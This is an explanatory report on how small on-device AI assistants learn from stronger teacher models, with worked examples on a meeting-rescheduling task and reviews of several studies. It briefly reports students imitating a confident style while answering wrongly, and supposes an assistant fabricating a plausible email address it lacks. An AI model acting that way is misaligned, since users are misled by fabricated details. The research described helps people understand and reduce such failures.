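# Imitation and reinforcement learning from teacher demonstrations for improving deployed AI assistants

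## What is being taught, who teaches it, and where does the training happen?

An AI assistant is a language model that carries out requests by writing text and operating other software, such as a calendar or a mail program. Assistants that run directly on a phone have only a few billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts), while the strongest models are far larger and run in data centers. Developers narrow the gap in ability by having the small model, the student, learn from a teacher, which can be a stronger model, a person or a script. In imitation learning, the student copies what the teacher does. In reinforcement learning, it tries the task itself and trains on a score for the result. Other methods mix the two by having the teacher correct or score the student's own attempts.

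*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces today's methods partly to 2011 work on learners that drift from an expert's examples, and partly to knowledge distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015. In distillation, a student model trains to match a teacher's full set of predictions instead of a single right answer.

### One request in eight steps

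Take an assistant with 3 billion parameters, running on a phone, whose user asks it to move Thursday's budget meeting to Friday and tell everyone invited. A competent attempt looks roughly like this:

1. Search the calendar for the budget meeting.
2. Open the event and read its length and the list of invitees.
3. Read the user's own calendar for Friday.
4. Look up when the invitees are free that day.
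5. Pick a slot that suits everyone and change the event.
6. Read the event again to check that the calendar saved the change.
7. Write a message giving the old time and the new one.
8. Send it to the invitees.

No single step is hard, but if the student opens the wrong event at step 2, it can do every later step correctly and still move the wrong meeting. An early mistake can also lead to situations that its training examples never covered, where it is more likely to make further mistakes. This is called compounding error.

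The assistant does all of this by writing tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads and writes. A calendar edit is a short string of tokens that the phone's software executes, and the calendar returns its reply as more tokens. The situation (often called the "state") is everything the model can use to choose its next action: the request, what it has written so far, and what the apps have returned. The policy is the rule that gives each possible next action a probability in each situation. Here the policy is the language model itself, and an action can be one token or a whole step, depending on the method. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with its situations, actions and results in order. A demonstration is a trajectory that a teacher produces for the student to copy.

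Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further on example texts. At each position, the update raises the probability of the token that comes next in the example. When the examples are a teacher's demonstrations, this is called behavior cloning. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that scores an attempt. In the meeting example, the reward might be 1 if the right event is in a free slot on Friday and every invitee has a correct message, and 0 otherwise. The student makes many attempts, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable.

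Training is off-policy when the trajectories come from someone else and on-policy when they come from the student. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares off-policy training to watching a chess grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but occur in positions a novice rarely reaches. On-policy reinforcement learning is closer to playing without a coach, where the player learns from their own games but is told only who won. Likewise, a reward of 0 for the meeting task doesn't show whether the student opened the wrong event or forgot to press send. Song and Zheng point out that even the student's own attempts become stale, and so are no longer on-policy, once further training has changed the student.

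One piece of mathematics recurs throughout the subject. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) · log( p(a) / q(a) ), summed over every possible action a.

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and its value depends on which one comes first. Suppose that at step 4 the teacher gives probability 0.9 to looking up the invitees' free times and 0.1 to changing the event at once, while the student gives 0.5 to each. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.37 with the teacher as p ("forward" KL) and about 0.51 with the student as p ("reverse" KL). Forward KL weights each disagreement by how often the teacher would take the action, while reverse KL weights it by how often the student would.

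### What each kind of teacher can give

Which methods are open to a developer depends heavily on what comes out of the teacher.

| Teacher | What it gives | What that permits |
|---|---|---|
| Script or person | The right action, such as "open Thursday's 2 p.m. event" | Behavior cloning; also corrections on the student's attempts, if the person is available or the script covers the situation |
| Closed model, reachable only through its text | Written actions, often with reasoning | Behavior cloning on that text; written corrections |
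| Open model, whose weights the developer can run | Text, plus a probability for every possible next token | The same, plus training the student to match those probabilities |
| Judge: a person, a model or an automatic check | A score or a ranking of attempts | Reinforcement learning; also discarding bad demonstrations before copying |

The rows describe roles, and one strong model can fill several of them, such as writing demonstrations and grading the student's attempts. "Open" refers more to access than to licensing, since a company that runs a private model on its own machines can also read its token probabilities.

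Song and Zheng distinguish these kinds of teaching by the information they provide. A written answer is one example of what to do. A judgment covers only the attempt the student made. Token probabilities also cover the alternatives the student did not choose, so the developer learns that looking up free times was the better option at step 4, and by how much. To get these probabilities, the developer runs the teacher on text written by the student, which is smaller and cheaper to run. The teacher only has to read the text, which Thinking Machines says takes a single forward pass (one run of the text through the model). The usual method also requires both models to share a vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens each can produce. If one model treats "rescheduled" as a single token and the other splits it in two, their probabilities can't be compared token by token.

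Developers who can see only a closed model's text can still recover some of this. Song and Zheng describe projects that ask the teacher to continue an answer the student has begun, which brings the teaching closer to the student's own situations. Others train a second model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's and use its output as a reward, or derive a checklist from the differences between those answers and reward the student for each item it satisfies. A scripted teacher can be exact and nearly free to run, but it offers no guidance in situations its programmer did not foresee, such as two budget meetings on the same Thursday.

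### Why the student is small

Memory is the first constraint. Three billion parameters at 16 bits each take up 6 GB. An iPhone 17 Pro has 12 GB, but Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann found in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) that iOS shut down their app when it used more than about 6 GB. Developers therefore quantize the model, storing each weight at lower precision. At 4 bits, the same weights need about 1.5 GB. Even with quantization, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the model size limit for 2026 flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola at roughly 4 billion parameters.

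A larger model is also slower and uses more battery. A conventional model reads all its weights to write each token, so a model twice as large is about twice as slow on the same hardware, and the meeting task may take several hundred tokens. Sending each request to a large model on a server avoids that work on the device, but it requires a network connection, adds a computing bill and creates a privacy problem, because the request may include the user's calendar, contacts and messages. Thinking Machines list privacy and lower running costs among the reasons to prefer small models. They add that a small model with stronger training often beats a larger generalist in the area it was trained for, which makes teaching a small assistant worthwhile.

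### Why the training happens elsewhere

Training a model takes much more memory than running it. For each parameter it adjusts, the usual procedure stores a gradient (the direction and size of the next adjustment) and two running values for the optimizer, the program that makes the adjustment. At 16 bits per value, the weights, gradients and optimizer values for a 3-billion-parameter model would take up 24 GB, twice the phone's memory.

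An adapter is a small set of added weights that training adjusts while the main model stays fixed. In LoRA, the most common kind, the adapter for a weight matrix W is the product of two thin matrices, and the model uses W plus that product. This reduces the number of trained parameters to a fraction of a percent of the original.

Geyko and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on an iPhone 17 Pro, using an adapter, 4-bit weights and some recomputation to save memory. Training one adapter on 405 of a user's past product reviews took 1.74 hours and 47% of a battery charge. The phone heated up and throttled itself, which cut throughput from 166 tokens per second to between 83 and 89 in their plugged-in runs, and no schedule of pauses recovered the lost speed. Training on a history of 987 reviews drained a full battery when it was little more than half done. The app had to stay open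 with the screen on throughout training. On a movie-tagging test, adapters trained on the phone helped as much as adapters trained on a server.

Training on a phone is possible for one user's short history and a simple prediction task, but teaching a new skill takes far more computation. Geyko and colleagues estimate that a full charge is enough to train on about 1.3 million tokens. Thinking Machines first trained their mathematics student on 400,000 prompts with teacher-written answers. At an assumed 500 tokens each, which is low for worked mathematics, that would take the phone about 150 charges and 26 days of continuous computing. The teacher would not fit in the phone's memory either, since a 32-billion-parameter model needs 16 GB even at 4 bits per parameter. Reinforcement learning requires further computation to generate the attempts. It also needs a safe place to practice, and a server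 can provide a simulated calendar and invitees so that a half-trained assistant doesn't practice step 8 on real colleagues.

Developers therefore usually train once, on servers, and send the result to every phone. Geyko and colleagues note that current phones ship with identical weights for all users. An update can replace the whole model or only an adapter, which is much smaller. In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) observed Apple's larger on-device model running on a Mac and found a main weight file of 4.95 GB and an adapter with 28.7 MiB of changeable weights, less than 1% as much. Simon guesses that Apple trains a small adapter for each of its own features and retrains it with each version of the operating system.

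### Apple's third-generation models

Apple's current models are the most prominent case of a phone assistant with a stronger teacher. Apple's technical overview describes five models, two of which run on the device. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters, the same size as the assistant in the meeting example. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion but activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time. It keeps the full set in flash storage, which is plentiful, and for each prompt loads the "experts" (blocks of weights) suited to that request into working memory. It can change the selection as it writes, but flash is too slow for it to do so at every token. Simon measured about 2 GiB of memory in use after a long request, including Apple's separate safety models, compared with about 15 GiB for an open model of similar size.

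Apple has openly acknowledged Google's involvement in its new models but has said little about the form it took. In a joint statement on January 12, Google (2026) and Apple announced that the next Apple models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". At the launch on June 8, Apple (2026) described them as "custom-built in collaboration with Google and its Gemini models". Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, gave the most specific account at a talk for journalists the same day. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) quotes him as saying that Apple trained the models on proprietary data with reinforcement learning and that they were "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models". In 9to5Mac's transcript, his remark applies to four models, including both on-device ones. Apple's technical overview mentions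 supervised fine-tuning followed by several stages of reinforcement learning, but not the Gemini outputs.

At the same event, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, told reporters that Apple uses none of the models that Google deploys to its customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026). This is compatible with Subramanya's remark, because a teacher model shapes the student's weights during training and isn't needed when the student runs.

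The press has claimed more than Apple has. In March 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google had given Apple complete access to Gemini in Apple's own data centers, and that Apple could train smaller models on Gemini's answers and written reasoning. MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* (2026) and The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access and uses distillation* summarize that report. Training on answers and written reasoning teaches a student model to produce similar text, possibly through quite different computations, so MacRumors overstates the result when it adds that the small models learn Gemini's "internal computations".

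The word "outputs" doesn't specify which row of the table Apple's teacher belongs in. Gemini may have written demonstrations, graded attempts, supplied token probabilities, or done some combination of these. Simon found that Core Advanced uses a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens that matches the one in Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. If the Gemini teacher uses that vocabulary too, Apple could have compared token probabilities directly, but the match doesn't show that it did.

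Apple's published results also do not isolate what the teacher contributed. Apple's graders preferred the new 3-billion-parameter model to its 2025 predecessor on 45.6% of text prompts and the older one on 23.3%, but the architecture, the data and the rest of the training may all have changed between the two. Apple states that it does not train these models on users' private data or interactions. However, according to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, people who opt in to an improvement program let Apple store and review their Siri requests.

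The meeting example requires more of a small model than Apple has publicly required of its own. Apple's new software lets a user change a calendar event by describing it, which covers the middle of the task. Apple names AFM 3 Cloud Pro, its most capable server model, for agentic tool use, which means chains of actions across apps, like the example's full eight steps.

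## How does an assistant learn by copying demonstrations?

The most direct way to use a teacher is to record it doing the task and train the student to do the same. Each recorded step becomes a training example, which pairs a situation s with the action a that the teacher took in it. Behavior cloning adjusts the student's weights, θ, to reduce this loss:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π_θ(a | s), summed over all N recorded steps.

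Here π_θ(a | s) is the probability the student gives to the teacher's action. Suppose at step 4 of the meeting task the teacher looks up the invitees' free times, and the student gives that action a probability of 0.5. The loss for the step is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. It falls to 0.11 when training raises the probability to 0.9. A starting probability of 0.01 would have given a loss of 4.6.

A language model writes an action as several tokens, and the action's loss is the sum of their losses. If looking up free times takes three tokens and the student gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, the action's probability is their product, about 0.5, and its loss is again about 0.69.

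The loss depends only on the probability the student gives to the teacher's action. At step 4, the loss is the same whether the student puts its remaining 0.5 probability on rereading the event, which is harmless, or on deleting it. The loss also penalizes a student that prefers a different but equally good order of steps.

### Copying text and copying probabilities

A teacher model doesn't always act the same way. In the earlier example, it looked up free times with probability 0.9 and changed the event at once with probability 0.1, while the student gave each action a probability of 0.5. Over many demonstrations, the student's average loss at this step is 0.693. Song and Zheng show that such a loss is the sum of the teacher's entropy, which measures how unpredictable its choices are, and the forward KL divergence from teacher to student. Here the entropy is 0.325 and the forward KL is 0.368.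 Training the student can't change the teacher's entropy, so it can reduce the loss only by reducing the forward KL. The average loss is lowest when the student also gives the two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*, reach the same result from the opposite direction. They start with a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, then replace each full comparison with an estimate from the one token the teacher wrote. The estimate is noisy but correct on average, and dropping the part that doesn't depend on the student leaves the ordinary fine-tuning loss.

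Using the teacher's full probabilities removes that noise. A hundred demonstrations that include the same situation would typically estimate the teacher's 0.9 probability to within about 0.03, while reading the probabilities directly gives the exact value. The method Hinton and colleagues described in 2015 uses these probabilities, and can also "soften" them to make the teacher's lesser preferences more visible. In 2016 Kim and Rush introduced sequence-level distillation, in which the student trains on the teacher's written output as if it were the correct answer. Developers who can see only a closed model's text use essentially this method.

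In both versions, the text before each prediction comes from the teacher, so the loss doesn't directly measure how the student behaves after its own mistakes. This matters most on long tasks.

### From a list of tasks to a trained phone agent

Most of the work in behavior cloning goes into the demonstrations. *MobileWeave* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of this work. The paper trains student models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to operate phone apps from screenshots by tapping, swiping and typing. The teacher, Qwen3.8-27B, has 27 billion parameters.

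He et al. first created tasks in MobileGym, a simulator with its own calendar, notes, messaging and other apps. A language model read each app's code and listed what the app can do, along with the kind of information each function takes and returns. Templates then combined these functions into small programs, 822 with a single goal and 1,376 with several. One task is to read a meeting's name and remarks, create a note from them and pin that note. Each program had to run successfully in the simulator before it became a task. The program supplied both the written instruction and the check for completion, so both used the same definition of success.

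Next, He and colleagues had the teacher attempt each of the 2,198 tasks eight times. They discarded any attempt that ended abnormally, failed the completion check or stalled, meaning it repeated the same action three or more times in a row while the screen stayed the same. The check examined only the result, so any sequence of taps that achieved the goal would pass. They then kept one good attempt per task, which left 1,332 trajectories averaging 11.56 steps, or 15,393 training examples. The students trained on these examples three times.

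With filtering, the student approximates the teacher's behavior on successful runs, which is better than the teacher's average behavior. However, the teacher produced no acceptable attempt at 866 of the tasks (39%), so the demonstrations lean toward tasks the teacher already does well.

After this training and a shorter second stage on stalls, the students completed the following percentages of tasks:

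| Benchmark | Apps in the training data? | 4B student, before and after | 8B student, before and after | 27B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileGym | Yes, with different tasks | 9.4 → 40.0 | 16.5 → 43.2 | 58.6 |
| AndroidWorld | No | 44.0 → 52.9 | 47.4 → 56.0 | 81.9 |
| AndroidLab | No | 40.3 → 54.6 | 43.2 → 64.5 | 68.1 |
| MobileWorld | No | 9.1 → 22.8 | 10.3 → 27.9 | 70.1 |

The 4-billion-parameter student is the closer of the two students in size to the meeting assistant. After training, it beat the untrained 8-billion-parameter model on all four benchmarks. The gains on unfamiliar apps are good evidence that the students learned more than the layout of MobileGym's screens. Still, on MobileWorld even the larger student completed well under half as many tasks as its teacher.

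The choice of tasks mattered as well as their number. He and colleagues trained one model only on single-goal tasks, then tested it on combinations of tasks that it could already do reliably. It usually succeeded, but on 42 combinations it completed only 9.2% of attempts. It would finish the first part, then either apply the next step to the wrong object or never move on. Adding 200 demonstrations with several unrelated goals raised the figure to 40.8%. When the goals in the added demonstrations depended on each other, it rose to 60.1%. The meeting task has the same kind of dependency, since the message at step 7 must state the time chosen at step 5. A student that has learned to edit events and write messages as separate tasks may still announce the wrong time.

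### Learning to get unstuck

Removing stalled attempts left the demonstrations with no examples of getting out of a stall, so the trained students often repeated an action while nothing happened on the screen.

He and colleagues therefore ran the trained student on the 866 tasks that the teacher had failed. Whenever the student got stuck in a loop, a second, stronger teacher, GPT-6.1 Sol, diagnosed the problem and took a single action, after which the student continued by itself. This produced 108 successful trajectories for the 8-billion-parameter student. The researchers trained on the second teacher's corrections and the student's own useful steps after them, but left out the steps inside the loops. They mixed three parts of the original demonstrations with one part of the new data.

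On MobileGym, the number of attempts containing a loop fell from about 95 to 75 per run, and the success rate rose from 40.8% to 44.3%. Success also rose by 2.6 points on AndroidWorld and 5.3 on AndroidLab, although none of the recovery examples came from their apps. In one test without the teacher, the student repeatedly tapped the button to submit a train booking, without effect, then noticed that it hadn't selected a passenger.

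Copying the original demonstrations accounted for most of the improvement on MobileGym, from 16.5% to 40.8%. The recovery stage added less but needed far fewer examples. It also wasn't pure copying, because the student's mistakes determined where the teacher stepped in.

### Scripts and models as demonstrators

He and colleagues used programs to define the tasks and a model to demonstrate them. The programs could complete each task by calling the apps' functions directly, but those calls don't show which button to tap on which screen. For an assistant that works through function calls, as in the meeting example, the program's calls could serve as the demonstration.

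A script is a more consistent teacher than a model. If a script always checks the user's calendar before the invitees' calendars, its entropy is zero and the student has one pattern to learn. A model may do the same job in several ways, which gives the student more variety but also more to learn. A model can also handle situations that a script doesn't cover, such as an unexpected pop-up or a meeting with an odd title.

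Tasks written by a language model are not automatically varied, though. For comparison, He and colleagues had a language model read the same app code and write tasks directly as text. About 15% of the 600 tasks used for training repeated an earlier task with a different object, such as asking for the remarks on a different calendar event. With 600 demonstrations from the same teacher for each set, students trained on the program-built tasks completed 38.0% of MobileGym tasks, compared with 29.2% for those trained on the directly written tasks.

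A script mostly takes programming time at the start, whereas a model takes computing time for every attempt. The 27-billion-parameter teacher made 17,584 attempts, about 13 for every trajectory that He and colleagues kept. Writing tasks directly also adds computing time, because the language model must reread the relevant app code for each request, while the program-based method reads each app's code once.

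### FunctionGemma and very narrow training

Google's FunctionGemma has only 270 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as the meeting assistant. It turns a request into a function call, a short structured command that the phone can execute. The *FunctionGemma model card* describes it as a base for further training on a developer's own functions and advises against using it directly for conversation.

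Google's main example is a dataset called Mobile Actions. According to *Fine-tune FunctionGemma 270M for Mobile Actions*, it covers seven functions: turning the flashlight on, turning it off, creating a contact, sending an email, showing a place on a map, opening the Wi-Fi settings and creating a calendar event. Each example in the dataset lists the available functions, gives background such as the current date and time, and pairs a user's request with the correct call. Training on this data raised accuracy on held-out requests from 58% to 85%.

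The resulting model is small and fast. On a Samsung S25 Ultra, it takes up 288 MB and starts responding in about 0.3 seconds. *On-Device Function Calling in Google AI Edge Gallery* (Zheng, Ferev and Law, 2026) reports a speed of 142 tokens per second on the older Pixel 7 Pro.

But the seven functions can't move a meeting, because none of them finds an existing event, reads a calendar or changes an event's time. The nearest available action is to create a second meeting on Friday, which leaves Thursday's in place. Even on requests the functions can handle, the trained model gets about one in seven wrong. Google's launch announcement, *FunctionGemma* (2025), recommends the model for apps with a defined set of actions and suggests passing harder requests to a larger model.

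Narrow training also makes gaps in the data more damaging. In *A Guide to Fine-Tuning FunctionGemma*, Ji (2026) trained the model to choose between searching a company's internal documents and searching Google. Ji warns that if a developer splits a sorted dataset in half without shuffling it, the model may train on only one tool and be tested on the other, with "catastrophic" results. The problem would not show up in the training loss, because the model would fit its training examples very well.

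### Sounding right without being right

Copying a teacher on a narrow task can work much better than copying it broadly. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers to a wide range of requests. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. However, the models did no better than before this training on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, and some scores fell. Adding more of the same data didn't help, but starting from a larger base model did.

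The student models had picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy structure. When asked to compare two reinforcement learning algorithms, one of them gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong. The raters often lacked the expertise or time to notice such errors. The behavior cloning loss may explain why the students learned style better than facts. A student is trained on phrasing and layout in almost every example, whereas any particular fact may appear only once.

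When Gudibande and colleagues instead trained a model on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to one kind of factual question, its accuracy on those questions rose sharply and approached ChatGPT's. FunctionGemma's improvement and the MobileGym results fit this pattern. In MobileGym, an automatic check also removed demonstrations that only looked successful.

Later studies find that students can copy the form of a teacher's work in subtler ways. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) examines students trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. Overall, their reasoning was about as long as the teacher's, but they distributed that length differently across problems. Their outputs were about 2.44 times as long as before training, regardless of how hard the problem was.

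Copying a teacher's procedure closely may do little to help an agent succeed. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares a 32-billion-parameter coding agent with its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The student used all the teacher's types of action, though it relied more on a few. Its successful attempts shared 20.4% of the teacher's patterns of tool use, and its failed attempts shared 19.3%. The paper suggests that closer mimicry could improve success, but a difference of about one percentage point is weak evidence for that.

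Even when a teacher's answers have been checked for correctness, a student may copy other things from them. In *Imprinting* (2026), students picked up their teachers' differing attitudes to harm from correct answers, even after another model had reworded those answers.

### Learning to make things up

Demonstrations can also contain facts that the student doesn't know. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a student can reduce its loss on such examples without learning the facts, by learning to produce the kind of answer that unfamiliar questions usually have. They call this an intelligent "blind guess". If the demonstrations answer obscure questions with specific names and dates, the student learns to give specific names and dates too, whether or not they are right.

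They tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one version of the training data, half the unfamiliar questions had the answer B and half had C. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's predictions drifted toward an even split between B and C, while on familiar questions it still favored the correct letter. In a second experiment, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know". The model then gave this answer more often as new questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, the model's refusals had no connection to what it knew.

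Training a model on new facts can also make it less accurate on facts it learned earlier. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 8,000 facts it had already learned and 8,000 it hadn't. Its accuracy on other previously learned facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new ones. Its accuracy did not fall like this when they trained it only on facts it had already learned.

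Kaplan and colleagues attribute the damage to interference between similar items. Invented facts about realistic names harmed the model's knowledge of real ones, but facts about random strings of characters did almost no harm, even when there were a million of them. A general habit of guessing would have caused similar harm in both cases. This doesn't refute Kang and colleagues, who studied questions the model couldn't answer in the first place. Both processes could occur in the same training run.

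The mix of training data also affects how often a model makes up facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that when everything in one category of knowledge is new to the model, training on even a small amount of it markedly increases made-up answers, including to unrelated questions.

One way to reduce forgetting is to limit how much training changes the student. Kaplan and colleagues added a KL penalty for departing from the predictions of an earlier copy of the same model. This cut the loss of known facts from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

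Another is to remove the unfamiliar facts from the demonstrations. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested a 4-billion-parameter model on each factual claim in its training answers and deleted the claims it couldn't consistently recall. When the trained model wrote short biographies of 500 people, the share of its claims supported by evidence was 56%, compared with 36% after ordinary training. But it declined to write about 252 of the people, up from 4, and the total number of supported claims fell by half. In a separate test, results improved only when all the factual claims in the training answers were familiar. Training on answers with half familiar claims worked no better than training on answers with none, so a loose filter may achieve little.

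Becker and colleagues did not count claims that the prompt already supplied, and much of the information a phone assistant needs is supplied in this way. The calendar's replies contain the meeting's time and the invitees' names, so the student can copy them without remembering them. The risk comes from demonstrations in which the teacher used information missing from the recording, such as an invitee's email address from an earlier conversation. If Kang and colleagues' explanation also holds for tool use, which they did not test, copying that step would train the student to make up a plausible address whenever it lacks the real one.

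## Why do copying mistakes grow over a long task, and how do corrections help?

Behavior cloning trains the student in situations that the teacher reached, but on a user's phone the student acts in situations created by its own earlier actions, a mismatch called covariate shift. The resulting errors can grow much faster than the length of the task, although under some conditions they don't grow with length at all.

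### A 1% error rate over 8, 20 and 100 steps

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that when a student copies a teacher on a task of T steps, the expected number of steps that go badly can grow with the square of T. In situations the teacher would reach, the student picks a wrong action with probability ε. In the worst case, one wrong action takes the student into a situation so unfamiliar that every later step goes badly too.

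The first mistake happens at step t with a probability of at most ε, and it spoils T − t + 1 steps, counting its own. Adding this up over all the steps gives:

expected bad steps ≤ ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1)/2 ≤ εT²

The exact figure is somewhat lower, because only one mistake can be the first. By step t, the student has gone wrong with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^t, and the sum of these probabilities from t = 1 to T is the expected number of bad steps. With an error rate of 1%, the results are:

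| Steps in the task | Chance of no mistake | Bad steps with no recovery | Bad steps if each mistake costs one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92% | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 82% | 2 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 37% | 37 | 1 |

Lengthening a task from 20 steps to 100 multiplies the damage by about 19 if the student never recovers from a mistake, but only by 5 if it recovers at once. The growth slows on very long tasks because a task of T steps can have at most T spoiled steps.

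This worst case can occur. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence one item at a time. The model errs 1% of the time when the previous item is correct, but by the paper's formula it makes about 29 mistakes in 100 items when it has to build on its own output.

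For a small phone model, a 1% error rate per step is probably optimistic. The 4-billion-parameter student that He and colleagues trained completed 40% of its MobileGym tasks. If those tasks took as many steps as the demonstrations (11.56 on average) and any mistake made the task fail, the student erred on about 7.6% of steps. At that rate, it would complete the eight-step meeting task without a mistake only 53% of the time. It would make an average of 2.3 bad steps if it never recovered from a mistake, and 0.6 if it always recovered immediately, so teaching it to recover could help a lot even on a task this short.

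### One mistake makes the next more likely

The table assumes the error rate stays at 1% until the first mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same assumption. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, its success rate falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a small gain in accuracy per step makes much longer tasks feasible.

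They then tested whether accuracy stays constant. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so it needed no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two 4-billion-parameter models were almost perfect on the first turn. Even so, within 15 turns the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, had the wrong total in more than half of its runs.

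To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. Even with a fully correct record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors. They suggest that because a language model has learned to continue text in the most likely way, it continues a record full of errors with more errors. Larger models were just as susceptible, but models that wrote out their reasoning before answering were not.

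This is a problem on a phone, where every token of written reasoning takes time and battery. Dividing the task may use less of both. *LEAD* (2026) also finds that accuracy falls on long sequences of simple steps at every model size, and that models need to break such tasks into parts to stay reliable. For example, a meeting assistant could write its message at step 7 from the saved event alone, without seeing its earlier false starts.

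### When length does no harm

Ross and Bagnell took the error rate as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied how low the error gets with a fixed number of demonstrations, and their results are much more favorable to plain copying.

Their main assumption is realizability, which means that some setting of the student's weights reproduces the teacher's policy exactly. They also assume that the student uses the same weights at every step, as a language model does, and that it trains on the log loss described in the previous section. If the teacher always does the same thing in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

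teacher's expected reward − student's expected reward ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of different policies the student could represent, and R is the largest total reward an attempt can earn. The task length T doesn't appear. If the reward is 1 for a correctly moved meeting and 0 otherwise, R is 1 and a longer task needs no more demonstrations than a shorter one. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals T, and the loss grows in proportion to T rather than T².

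The proof compares whole attempts by the student and the teacher at the same request. Until the first step where they would act differently, they face the same situations, so the chance that they ever differ is the same whichever of them is in control. The teacher's demonstrations are therefore enough to measure that chance. If they never differ, they earn the same reward, and if they do, the student loses at most R. The log loss, summed over a demonstration, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student would have produced all of the teacher's actions, so minimizing it reduces the chance that they differ at any step.

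This is compatible with the quadratic bound, because the same number of demonstrations can reduce the error per step further when each one is longer. A student that errs on 1% of steps makes at least one mistake in 63% of 100-step attempts, so long demonstrations make such a student easy to tell apart from a perfect copy.

The formula shows how the error changes with task length but gives little information about the error's size. A model with 3 billion 4-bit weights has so many possible settings that the bound would become informative only after about 67 billion demonstrations, far more than real models learn from.

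In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a walking figure and an Atari game, the gap between student and teacher did not widen appreciably as episodes got longer. Each student had the same architecture as its teacher, which guaranteed realizability. But on a language task, in which a model had to close a series of open brackets in the right order, students did worse on longer sequences, and the researchers found signs that these required a more complex policy. Longer phone tasks often require a more complex policy too. For example, scheduling a meeting with twelve invitees takes more steps than scheduling one with two, and is also harder.

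The teacher's consistency also matters. When the teacher varies its actions at random, as a model that samples its answers does, the guaranteed limit on error falls with the square root of the number of demonstrations. Halving it then takes four times as many demonstrations, instead of the twice as many needed with a consistent teacher such as a script. If each step also earns its own reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length.

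Foster and colleagues also proved that, under the same assumptions, no method of correcting the student on its own attempts can improve on these guarantees in general. This result is a serious challenge to the usual argument for corrections, but it depends on the student being able to copy the teacher exactly.

### When the student cannot represent the teacher

If no setting of the student's weights reproduces the teacher's policy, the problem is misspecified. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) describes the resulting error as irreducible, because neither a better algorithm nor more computation removes it. Training may add further error by failing to find the best student the architecture allows.

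A small calculation shows how the log loss can pick the wrong student. Suppose the teacher's answers are 300 tokens long and training has to choose between two students:

- Student A copies the teacher perfectly on 999 requests out of 1,000. On the remaining one, an odd kind of repeating meeting, it gives each of the teacher's tokens only a tenth of the probability that the teacher does.
- Student B reproduces the teacher's whole answer with probability 0.55 on every request.

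A's extra loss on the odd request is 300 × ln 10, or about 691, which averages 0.69 per request. B's loss is −ln 0.55, or about 0.60, on every request. The log loss therefore favors B, even though A copies the teacher's answer correctly 99.9% of the time and B does so only 55% of the time. If the answers were 30 tokens long instead of 300, A's average loss would be 0.07 and the log loss would favor A.

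*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares the student that training finds with the best one available, measuring how far each student's distribution of whole answers is from the teacher's. With ordinary log loss, the trained student's squared distance can exceed the best student's by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the length of the answer, and in extreme cases this factor has no limit.

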